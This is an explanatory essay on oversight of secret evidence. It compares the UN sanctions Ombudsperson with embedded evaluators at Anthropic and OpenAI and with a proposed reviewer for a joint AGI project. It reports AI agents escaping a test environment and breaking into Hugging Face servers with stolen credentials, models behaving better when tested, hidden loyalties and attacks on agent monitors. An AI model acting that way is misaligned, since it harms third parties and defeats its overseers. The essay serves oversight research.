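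These documents make it easier for a state to share secrets, but they do not guarantee that it will share everything relevant to a case. A state without one can still volunteer information. Malanjum preferred to agree on terms before a case arose, because there is little time during one to negotiate what a state will show and how the information may be used in the report.

In practice, states varied widely in how much they told him. Between March and September 2024 he received 17 submissions containing information, and four states replied that they had none. In the two cases that finished during those months, seven states did not answer. Some designating states sent detailed material, but others gave only their opinion on whether the person should stay listed. The Monitoring Team's information on the four cases then pending was "not extensive". Another case had no designating state to defend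 the listing, because the Security Council had named the person in a resolution.

The Ombudsperson is subject to originator control too. In Resolution 2734, adopted in June 2024, the Council confirmed that the Ombudsperson must respect any confidentiality restrictions set by the state that provided the information. A state might let the Ombudsperson read an intercepted message but forbid any mention of it in the report. The committee would then have to consider the Ombudsperson's conclusion without seeing some of the evidence for it.

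### When a state keeps its evidence back

An Ombudsperson who suspects that a state has more evidence can ask again, question officials in its capital and look for public sources. If the state still refuses, the Ombudsperson decides without the missing material. Malanjum wrote that he based his analysis "solely" on information gathered during the review and made no assumptions about what the committee had seen when it listed the person. Once a petitioner has given his side, states that want to keep him on the list have to answer it. They should provide more than the narrative summary, or at least explain why the summary is still valid.

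This approach gives a designating state a strong reason to cooperate, because secret evidence cannot help its case unless the Ombudsperson sees it. It also guards against the mistake IPCO made when it accepted MI5's assurances without supporting records. An Ombudsperson who relied on a state's word that it held convincing evidence would leave the petitioner in much the same position as Kadi before 2008.

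The approach has a security drawback. A state may have good evidence from an informant whose life would be at risk if anyone outside its own agency learned of it. The state may then have to choose between exposing the informant and letting a dangerous person off the list. It could try to persuade the other committee members, but they might also want to see the evidence.

The petitioner has less protection if the missing evidence would help him. Suppose an intelligence agency shows the Ombudsperson three reports that the petitioner funded Al-Qaida but withholds a fourth saying that the source had confused him with his cousin. A rule against counting unseen evidence doesn't help him, because the Ombudsperson has no reason to doubt the three reports. IPCO's inspectors could choose files from MI5's records, but an Ombudsperson sees only what a state decides to send. Asking several states about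 the petitioner may expose a contradiction, unless they all got their information from the same source.

### What leaves the committee room

The public learns very little about individual decisions. When the committee removes a name, a press release identifies the person and the office adds the name to the dated case list on its website. When a request fails, the petitioner's name stays secret. The twice-yearly reports give statistics and describe problems with the procedure, but the comprehensive reports on individual cases are confidential.

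Petitioners have gained more from recent changes than the public has. Resolution 2734 now entitles them to a redacted comprehensive report instead of a summary, whether or not their petitions succeed. Prost had pressed for fuller reasons years earlier. Malanjum said the redacted report is nearly complete, with cuts only for security, and that giving reasons is essential to due process. Chekkouri received his copy two weeks after his removal from the list.

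In 2017 an interested state outside the committee could read the Ombudsperson's report only with the committee's approval. Since June 2024 the office has had to send it at once to the designating state, the petitioner's own country, and states that contributed substantive information. Their representatives can attend the presentation and comment, but they leave before the committee deliberates. Malanjum said their presence had improved the discussions.

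Access to past reports is less equal. The five permanent members have the old reports, but the ten elected members, who serve for two years, may not. If a petitioner applies again, some of the states considering his request may not know why the previous one failed. In September 2024 Malanjum proposed attaching the earlier report to the new one.

He also suggested publishing redacted reports on people whom the committee had removed from the list, an idea that a state outside the committee had raised at a public meeting that month. Readers could then see how the Ombudsperson reasoned, at least in successful cases. But he warned that states might share less if they knew their information could become public after a removal. He raised the matter with the committee's chair in October 2024, and by March 2025 he was waiting for a new chair so he could continue the discussion.

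One compromise would be to publish the reasoning without the evidence. A report could list which allegations the Ombudsperson accepted, which lacked support, and how many states had refused to help. This would reveal little about sources and let outsiders see whether the office applied the same standard to different people.

### A consultant without security of tenure

The Ombudsperson must not seek or accept instructions from any government, but works on a consultant's contract within the UN's administration. In remarks published by the United Nations (2023), Malanjum agreed with his predecessors that these arrangements did not fully guarantee the office's independence. He added that nobody had ever approached him about how to do his work or what to recommend.

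His report the following September was more pointed. He wrote that he could not tell states which way he was leaning before submitting a report, and that they should not try to "influence or coax" him towards a result. He didn't accuse any state of having tried. But such a warning would carry more weight from someone with a secure contract.

UN officials and the Security Council have partly responded to the complaints. The office has its own budget as a separate UN mission, and Malanjum said officials increasingly let him manage his staff independently. In 2024 the Council asked for steps to "further strengthen" the office, whereas earlier resolutions had said "continue to strengthen". Malanjum thought the measures taken so far had not solved the structural problem. Some states may be wary of a stronger office. After the vote on the 2024 resolution, Algeria's representative stressed that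 member states should drive listing and removal.

A cash shortage at the UN then made matters worse. Malanjum reported in March 2025 that his contract depended on budget approval, and that the UN could not guarantee the money for longer periods. For one case, officials told him there were no funds for travel, so he cancelled interviews with the petitioner and a character witness, and meetings with the authorities. The committee granted two extra months, and he made the trip when money became available. He did not think this delay had made the procedure unfair, but he feared that further travel restrictions would. Some governments will discuss sensitive intelligence only in person, so a cut in the travel budget can also limit the intelligence available to the Ombudsperson.

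Translation also became slower. The committee receives each report in the UN's six official languages, and late translations delayed its decisions. In the five cases above, 56 to 101 days passed between the report's submission and its presentation.

The post is especially vulnerable when its holder leaves, because there is no deputy. In early 2018, the office was operating "informally" until a new Ombudsperson arrived, according to a United Nations update. The next Ombudsperson, the Swiss judge Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, resigned effective 17 December 2021. The office submitted two of his reports early so that he could file them before he left (United Nations (2021)).

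Malanjum also left early. Secretary-General António Guterres had reappointed him until 13 February 2027, the longest UN rules allowed, but on 4 March 2025 he gave notice that he would resign on 1 October. He gave no reason in his March report. He hoped that almost seven months' notice would prevent another vacancy, and he warned the petitioner in his newest case that his departure might affect the case. It is unclear how soon a successor took over.

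The office's mandate runs until June 2027, and the Security Council plans to review it by 17 May that year. The committee has also been without a chair, in March 2025 and again in February 2026, when the Council's president signed the United Nations' *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026) in the chair's place.

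## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

The UN Ombudsperson sees only the evidence that states choose to send. Outside evaluators of AI likewise used to see only what companies chose to show them, and often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. In the second half of 2026, two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to let some evaluators work on their premises. An embedded evaluator, an outsider with access like an employee's, is the closest thing the AI industry has to a cleared reviewer. But these evaluators have no legal power to demand anything, and the company under review decides which secrets to cut from their reports.

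### Why evaluators moved inside

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive or undermine the people in charge of them, made the case for the change in September. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst accidents could happen while a company is using a new model internally, long before the public can buy it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

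An incident that summer strengthened the argument. In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. Apollo pointed out that testing the final model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. OpenAI brought in METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California, to investigate, and METR published a report in late August.

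In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators ongoing access and called on the other leading companies to do the same. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

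The comparison with bank supervisors overstates the power of embedded evaluators. A supervisor who meets resistance can call on a regulator with legal powers, while an embedded evaluator can only complain in public or leave.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions. Lord Elton made a similar argument in 1984 for a reviewer of terrorism laws, although in Anthropic's case the secrets belong to a business.

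*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment and space in its offices. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require what it describes as narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

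Anthropic chose METR but does not pay it for the work. Under its published criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR accepted nothing from Anthropic except free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR can afford this because donors fund it. In August it said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. METR is therefore more financially independent than the British terrorism reviewer, who is paid by the department under review.

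METR lacks the protection of a fixed term. Its access depends on a voluntary promise, so Anthropic could end that access, or gradually show METR less, without anyone's approval.

### Twice as fast

METR's first major report from inside Anthropic appeared on 5 November. It examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which outsiders could hardly assess. If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, progress could become too fast for people to supervise. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, so the work began two months before the public announcement. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

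METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on tasks with clear instructions and goals at around twice its average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate relies heavily on an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. On Anthropic's version of this index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' abilities, making the later rise look steeper, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to the tests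 than other companies' models.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. Outsiders can roughly check the trend in test scores because companies and researchers publish many of the scores. The 80% figure is much harder to check because it depends on what Anthropic's staff were doing and what else had changed at the company.

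### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, though it said its aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR reported that the company had cut a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made cuts, and whether any finding depended significantly on them. It did so at the top of the report, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that some cuts were hard to describe without revealing the secret information, and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. British law requires less disclosure from a prime minister who cuts the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's annual report.

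Readers therefore know quite precisely how much they still have to take on trust. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

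Anthropic's reason for the cuts is plausible. If METR had described which techniques were speeding up research, rivals could have copied them and made the race even faster, which METR and Anthropic both say they fear. But the cuts also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and nobody outside the company and METR can tell whether each one was necessary. Anthropic also has less reason to withhold the full version from a parliamentary committee than from the public, because the committee does not build AI. A committee without secure arrangements might leak, so Anthropic could reasonably refuse to send it the file. It could still let a government body with experience of keeping such secrets read both versions and report whether the public one is fair. Britain's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on the safety and security of its models, would be an obvious candidate.

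For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report after the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. Anthropic still decides which of its secrets METR can disclose, so working inside the company has probably expanded what METR can see more than what it can publish.

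### Two versions of a risk report

The access was most useful where METR could compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. Anthropic regularly publishes assessments of its models' dangers, called Risk Reports, and METR received the private version of the August 2026 report.

In the public version of its report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one important indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

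In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Even a difference as small as that between 1.97 and 2 matters when a company has promised to act at a certain level.

METR read both versions of Anthropic's report from the start and told the public how they differed. Anthropic also deserves some credit, because it had the right to cut non-public information but left in an embarrassing comparison. The open version of Sir Jonathan Jones's report on MI5 needed a check like METR's.

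METR had criticised Anthropic before getting this access. In May METR (2026) reviewed the same section of the February Risk Report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR objected to the small sample and the way the questions were asked, and said that reliable answers to such questions are hard to get. In March a METR employee had spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses.

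### How independent is METR?

Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it had too few staff and was too close to the company, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR itself has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people whose books they were checking.

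METR's published criticisms partly answer the concern that it is too close to Anthropic, since a captive evaluator would be unlikely to tell readers that a Risk Report failed to support its conclusion. Some closeness may also be unavoidable, as it was in David Anderson's bulk powers review. Few people can judge research at a leading AI company, and many of them know one another. METR could still bar anyone with a close personal tie to Anthropic from the team that assesses it, and publish that rule.

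Gyges is right that Anthropic can end the arrangement. The bad publicity that would follow protects METR, as it does the British terrorism reviewer. That threat works well to deter a company from openly ending the arrangement, but less well to deter it from answering questions more slowly or declining to renew.

The November report also did little to test METR's arrangement with Anthropic. Amodei had been arguing since September that AI was speeding up its own development and that companies should slow down, so METR's main finding supported his case. The arrangement will be easier to judge after METR has told Anthropic something that threatens a major product.

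### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They will examine whether OpenAI's models behave as intended and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. Each has an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The protocols also cover how to settle disputes and disclose conflicts of interest.

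Apollo and Transluce have published some of their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert human control or the training of their successors. They will look for this in training, tests and OpenAI's internal use of the models, and will study whether anyone could detect it from the models' written reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower, six-week project. Transluce staff will check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

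| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What they may see | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | What the agreed scope allows |
| Who decides on cuts | Anthropic, without a veto over the whole report | OpenAI, which can also request delays |
| What readers learn about cuts | That they were made, and whether findings depended on them | Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work |
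| How it ends | Anthropic can withdraw a voluntary promise | Apollo's pilot ends after four months and Transluce's after six weeks, unless OpenAI agrees to more |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which Mowshowitz considered plausible, but did not mention Altman's promise.

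A limited scope makes secrets easier to protect and produces an answer to a definite question, but somebody has to know beforehand where to look. The inspectors who examined the Agent X file found the crucial document because they could read all of it. An assessor allowed to review only OpenAI's tests might never find a problem in how staff use the models.

The pilots are too new to have produced much. If Transluce started when it announced its project on 13 November, its six weeks would end around Christmas, and Apollo's four months would run into March 2027. In October, METR reported on a separate exercise at OpenAI, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system the company uses to detect misbehaving AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

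### Three dismissals

Evaluators learn a great deal from talking with staff, who know which documents matter and what the official account leaves out. A dispute at OpenAI shortly before the pilots raised doubts about how freely employees can speak.

In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They posted a letter about their dismissal on 8 October, and the company replied the next day. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied that it had dismissed them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, and did not say what the information was or who had received it.

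Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident at the company's invitation. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor and, according to the letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before its short-term corporate interests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes the underlying disagreement as being about how staff may work with outside evaluators.

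These accounts do not entirely contradict each other. A researcher could break a rule about confidential information while sincerely doing a job that involved talking to METR. OpenAI may have good reasons not to describe the information in public. But without seeing the policy and the messages, an outsider cannot tell whether the three were careless, the rule was unclear, or the company used it as a pretext.

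The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the case had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. Whoever was right about the case, an OpenAI employee who has seen a colleague lose his job, apparently over messages to METR, will probably check with a manager before answering an evaluator's question, or give a shorter answer. By contrast, the law requires MI5 staff to answer the Investigatory Powers Commissioner.

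OpenAI's protocols for its new assessors include rules on discussions with employees. The most useful rule would let staff answer any question within the agreed scope and bar the company from punishing them for their answers unless they knowingly share something outside that scope. The assessors should also be free to report if employees stop talking to them.

### From invitations to audits

All these arrangements began with an invitation from the company. In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) proposed a more systematic framework for auditing the leading developers. Its four levels of assurance range from a time-limited examination of a system to continuous checks, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

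For its November report, METR had much better access than an ordinary outside tester, but it worked for 11 weeks and relied on Anthropic's records and staff interviews. There is no sign that Anthropic misled METR, but the Agent X case showed that this kind of review can fail when somebody lies. An audit at AVERI's highest level would need evidence that the company could not secretly alter, such as secure logs of what its computers had been running.

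An Illinois law imposes audit duties on AI developers from 2028. This removes the main weakness of METR's position, that a company can avoid scrutiny by ending a voluntary agreement. But a developer that can choose and pay its auditor may still prefer a lenient one, and the public learns little from an audit if the company can keep most of the report confidential.

### Government tests under a secret framework

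The US government also tests the most advanced models, under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. A government can offer things METR cannot, such as classified knowledge of how hostile states might misuse a model. But the White House said it would keep the framework for the tests secret.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A company that knew the test questions could train its model to pass them, and a list of the dangerous abilities that officials look for might give attackers ideas. These are reasons to hide the questions, but they apply much less to the rules, such as which models the government tests, what counts as failing and what happens to a model that fails. As with police raids, the government could publish the rules and keep the details secret.

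METR's report on Anthropic omits much of its evidence, but readers know what METR set out to measure, how long it spent, how uncertain it was and that the company made large cuts to the report. If officials announced that a model had passed a test under a secret framework, readers would not know what the test measured. A cleared reviewer could read the framework and a sample of results, then report publicly whether the tests were demanding and whether officials had applied them equally to every company.

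## A cleared reviewer for a secret international AI project

The secret American tests belong to one government, which could let a reviewer read the framework at any time. If several governments secretly built advanced AI together, none could grant that access alone. The proposal is that they agree in advance to admit a cleared reviewer. No such project is publicly known. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) argued for an American-led project with allies, but governments had held no significant talks about the details at the time. No published plan seems to describe the reviewer in full, though several contain parts of the idea.

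### Plans for a joint project

The most concrete plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Nine countries would found the project: the five members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries important to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The model for the project is Intelsat, the international venture that built the first global satellite communications network.

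The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. To stop the United States from taking the results for itself, every founding government would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt each model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and give every founder a part. Nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

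The draft treaty would have the governments watch one another, but it creates no independent auditor or inspector to watch the project for the public and requires no public report. Forethought presents the plan as tentative and probably wrong in its details, so the omission may mean little.

Inspection gets more attention in plans for a purely American project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress. The project would need the board's approval before training a larger model or using one for research. A special inspector general could audit the project's safety work, because the government's existing watchdogs probably lack the expertise. The Defense Department's inspector general is a precedent for publishing redacted reports. The department must send Congress reports of the inspector's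 findings twice a year and publish them within 60 days, leaving out material that would threaten national security.

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) relay a former senior intelligence executive's suggestion for an "ombudsman of AI control", a full-time expert with some authority over what the project develops and uses. The ombudsman would report to the project's leaders, and so would be closer to an internal adviser than to a cleared reviewer.

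Two other proposals are more like a cleared reviewer, and both come from people who worry that those in charge of an AI might misuse it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends giving independent auditors enough access to confirm that a project's disclosures are accurate and its redactions appropriate. It also recommends that legislatures, courts and ideally allied nations oversee any centralised project. Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* calls on Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch, which would report to Congress and publish its results where possible.

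### How secret the project could be

Harris and Harris believe that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the product of a very expensive training run for almost nothing, and a saboteur could damage the model or the data centre. Some results are also dangerous in themselves, such as a report on how testers got a model to help design a biological weapon.

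Belfield points out that a country that expects to lose the AI race might respond with cyber-attacks or even military strikes, which gives the project a motive to hide its progress. But a rival that can see nothing of the project may fear a surprise attack. Belfield suggests a joint project could calm such fears by sharing redacted risk assessments with its adversaries.

A project whose existence is secret could not have a public reviewer. The American government paid for part of the Manhattan Project from an account that it hid from Congress and even from the Vice President. A reviewer of such a project could not publish anything about its safety rules without revealing that the project existed. The member countries would at least have to acknowledge the project, name its members and publish its main rules. Belfield expects that an allied project would need to do so anyway, since it could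 cost hundreds of billions of dollars and several countries would debate it. The realistic candidate for a public reviewer is therefore a project that, like GCHQ, is publicly known but does secret work.

### What the reviewer would need to find out

One of the reviewer's tasks would be to check whether the project had followed its own safety rules. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes checkpoints before training starts, after the main stage of training, before staff use the model internally and whenever the model gains access to new systems. At each checkpoint, technical staff would present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, and they could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved.

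A reviewer could check this without repeating all the science, by looking at whether each vote came before the work it approved, whether the board saw the worst test results as well as the best, and what happened to staff who objected. Judging whether a safety case was right would be much harder. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody may be able to write a convincing one for a very advanced model, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause at times. The reviewer could check whether those pauses happened.

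The reviewer would also have to find out whether one member had gained a hidden advantage. An engineer might use a version of the model without safeguards to help his own government, or copy the weights while they were decrypted. Splitting the weights between founders makes a secret copy harder to make, but the model still has to run on computers in some country, and Forethought would put half the computing power in the United States. The reviewer would need records of who used the model, for what purpose and with how much computing power.

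Finally, someone might have given the model a concealed loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular actor, such as a state or a company executive, without its operators, auditors or users knowing. Forethought's draft treaty says the project should set rules for its AI, such as a ban on loyalty to any one country or person, but somebody would have to check that the finished model complied with them.

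A reviewer would need to examine more than the model's answers. The Foundation for American Innovation describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. Teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that auditors also see the training code, its full change history and other relevant logs, because inserting a sophisticated loyalty may take unusual techniques that leave traces in these records.

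The Foundation for American Innovation argues that a government has no incentive to look for AI that is loyal to itself. A joint project has an advantage over a national one here, because eight of its nine governments would badly want to know about a model that favoured the ninth. But the public would need the reviewer most when all nine wanted to hide something from voters, such as a safety test they had agreed to skip, and the governments would be much less keen to expose that.

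### Who appoints, clears and pays the reviewer

In Britain, a minister appoints the reviewer, a single vetting system clears them, and Parliament receives the report. A joint project would have to replace each of these arrangements.

Under Forethought's voting rules, the United States could choose and dismiss a reviewer alone if the treaty treated this as an ordinary decision. If the treaty treated it as a major decision, at least six of the nine founders would have to agree, though the United States could still block any candidate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty to restrict AI development, has a related weakness. A council of states would appoint the head of its technical body and approve "challenge inspections", so a member state might help decide whether inspectors could visit its own data centres.

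A safer design would give the reviewer one long, non-renewable term and allow dismissal only if judges from several countries confirmed serious misconduct. Deputies of different nationalities could take over automatically, so no government could disable the office by removing people, as the American president did with the privacy board.

*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a draft set of rules for a technology company, would let managers change its review body only after giving the company's AI staff 30 days' notice and disclosing any unresolved findings of non-compliance. A treaty could protect the reviewer by requiring the same notice and disclosure to the public. Governments would then have to publish a list of unresolved findings before closing the reviewer's office.

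Clearance would be harder to arrange. The Five Eyes countries already share sensitive information, but four of the proposed founders are outside the alliance. If the reviewer had to negotiate with each state separately, as the UN Ombudsperson does, one state's refusal could hide part of the project. The founders would have to promise in the treaty to accept one another's vetting. Belfield suggests that American security agencies could run the project's personnel security, which might reassure the United States but would let it exclude a reviewer by withdrawing clearance. Vetting officers from several states should make that decision together.

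Originator control may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the project itself owns its models and other intellectual property. If the same rule covered access logs, training data and test results, the reviewer could read them without asking any member's permission. Governments would still own the intelligence they contributed, such as a report on a rival's AI programme or classified knowledge used to design a weapons test. They could agree in advance to let the reviewer read this material, and decide case by case whether the reviewer may publish anything from it.

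No government is likely to let foreigners publish its secrets, so each would probably insist on a veto over passages that contained them. The reviewer should be free to tell readers about the cuts and whether any of them affected a conclusion, as METR can at Anthropic. A small group of judges from different countries could also read the full and redacted reports and state whether the redacted one was fair. The length of a gap can help readers guess the missing words, so Harris and Harris randomised it when they published their own report with passages blacked out.

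Each of the nine members has its own parliament, and sending every parliament a copy of the closed report would increase the risk of a leak. Cleared legislators could instead read it at a secure site. The open report should come out in every member country on the same fixed day, so that no government could hold it back. The treaty would also have to name a court where the reviewer could challenge the project's refusal to hand over a document, because international organisations usually have immunity from national courts.

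Even with full access, a small office could soon fall behind the project. The staff of a single leading project might understand how to create and detect secret loyalties far better than anyone outside, according to *AI-Enabled Coups*, and the AI systems they used for an audit might be disloyal themselves. The reviewer would need permanent technical staff, some computing power and an AI system from another developer, though that system would probably be weaker than the one under review. If the treaty set the office's budget as a share of the project's, the two budgets would grow at the same rate.

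### One reviewer, a panel or national watchdogs

The members may still need a new office, even though most of them already have cleared watchdogs, because these watchdogs seldom work together. about:intel's *Oversight Cooperation* describes how European intelligence agencies grew closer after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and those in Paris in 2015, while the bodies that monitor them rarely cooperated directly, let alone investigated together. Information can therefore escape review when it crosses a border.

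Canada had the same problem within one country. Its departments could cooperate on national security, but its review bodies worked separately, which left a gap between them. Canada created its National Security and Intelligence Review Agency to solve this, according to a meeting summary from Australia's inspector-general of intelligence (IGIS, 2025).

Closing the gap between countries has been slower. Watchdogs from Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland started a joint project in 2015, according to *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation*. The paper suggests that watchdogs could cooperate more if they all had equal access to information from abroad. In November 2018 the five were still warning that data exchanges between agencies might go unreviewed. IPCO's *Strengthening oversight* (2018) records that Sir Adrian Fulford, then the British commissioner, welcomed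 their work and that his office intended to contribute.

The Five Eyes watchdogs have a council, FIORC, that meets at least once a year. Its *2025 Annual Meeting of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council* describes four days of talks in London, where IPCO and its Australian counterpart presented a case study on the law on sharing information overseas and the problems it creates for oversight. The council also has networks on subjects such as law, technology and inspections, and in 2024 its members discussed lending one another staff, according to IGIS. The summary of the London meeting does not mention a joint inspection, and it says members are still exploring how to make oversight more collaborative.

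A joint AI project could fall into this gap. Suppose a British engineer working in a Dutch data centre sends part of a model to a server in the United States. The British watchdog can ask who employed the engineer, the Dutch one can examine the building's records, and the American one can inspect the server. What each finds might look innocent on its own, and none would have the right to combine the three findings.

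| | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single reviewer | Sees the whole project and can act quickly | Governments have only one person to pressure or discredit |
| Panel from several states | Harder for one government to control | Members may protect their own countries |
| National watchdogs pooling their work | Already have staff, clearance and legal powers | Each one's powers stop at the border |

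A panel of three or five with one shared team of inspectors looks like the best compromise. The inspectors would see the whole project, and the panel could decide by majority and publish dissents, as the American privacy board did in 2014. National watchdogs would still be useful for following leads into a member country's agencies, where an international inspector might have no right to go.

### Twenty improper records

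Suppose the project logs 10,000 uses of its most capable model in one year, and 20 of them are improper. In each case, an engineer on loan from a member state used the model to plan cyber-attacks for his own government. The reviewer doesn't know this and reads 200 records chosen at random.

Each improper record has a 98% chance of being outside the sample. The chance that all 20 are outside it is about 0.98^20, or 67%, so the reviewer has only a 33% chance of finding at least one. If the reviewer reads 1,500 records, each improper record has an 85% chance of being missed, and the chance of missing all 20 falls to about 4%. The reviewer then has a 96% chance of finding at least one, and finds three on average.

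This assumes that the reviewer recognises an improper record when reading it, but the engineer might have described his work as a security test. If the reviewer sees through only half of such descriptions, the larger check succeeds about 79% of the time.

It also assumes that the system logged all 20 uses. The next table shows the chance of finding at least one if some are missing from the log.

| Records checked | All 20 logged | Only 5 logged | None logged |
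|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 33% | 10% | 0% |
| 1,500 | 96% | 56% | 0% |
| Every record | 100% | 100% | 0% |

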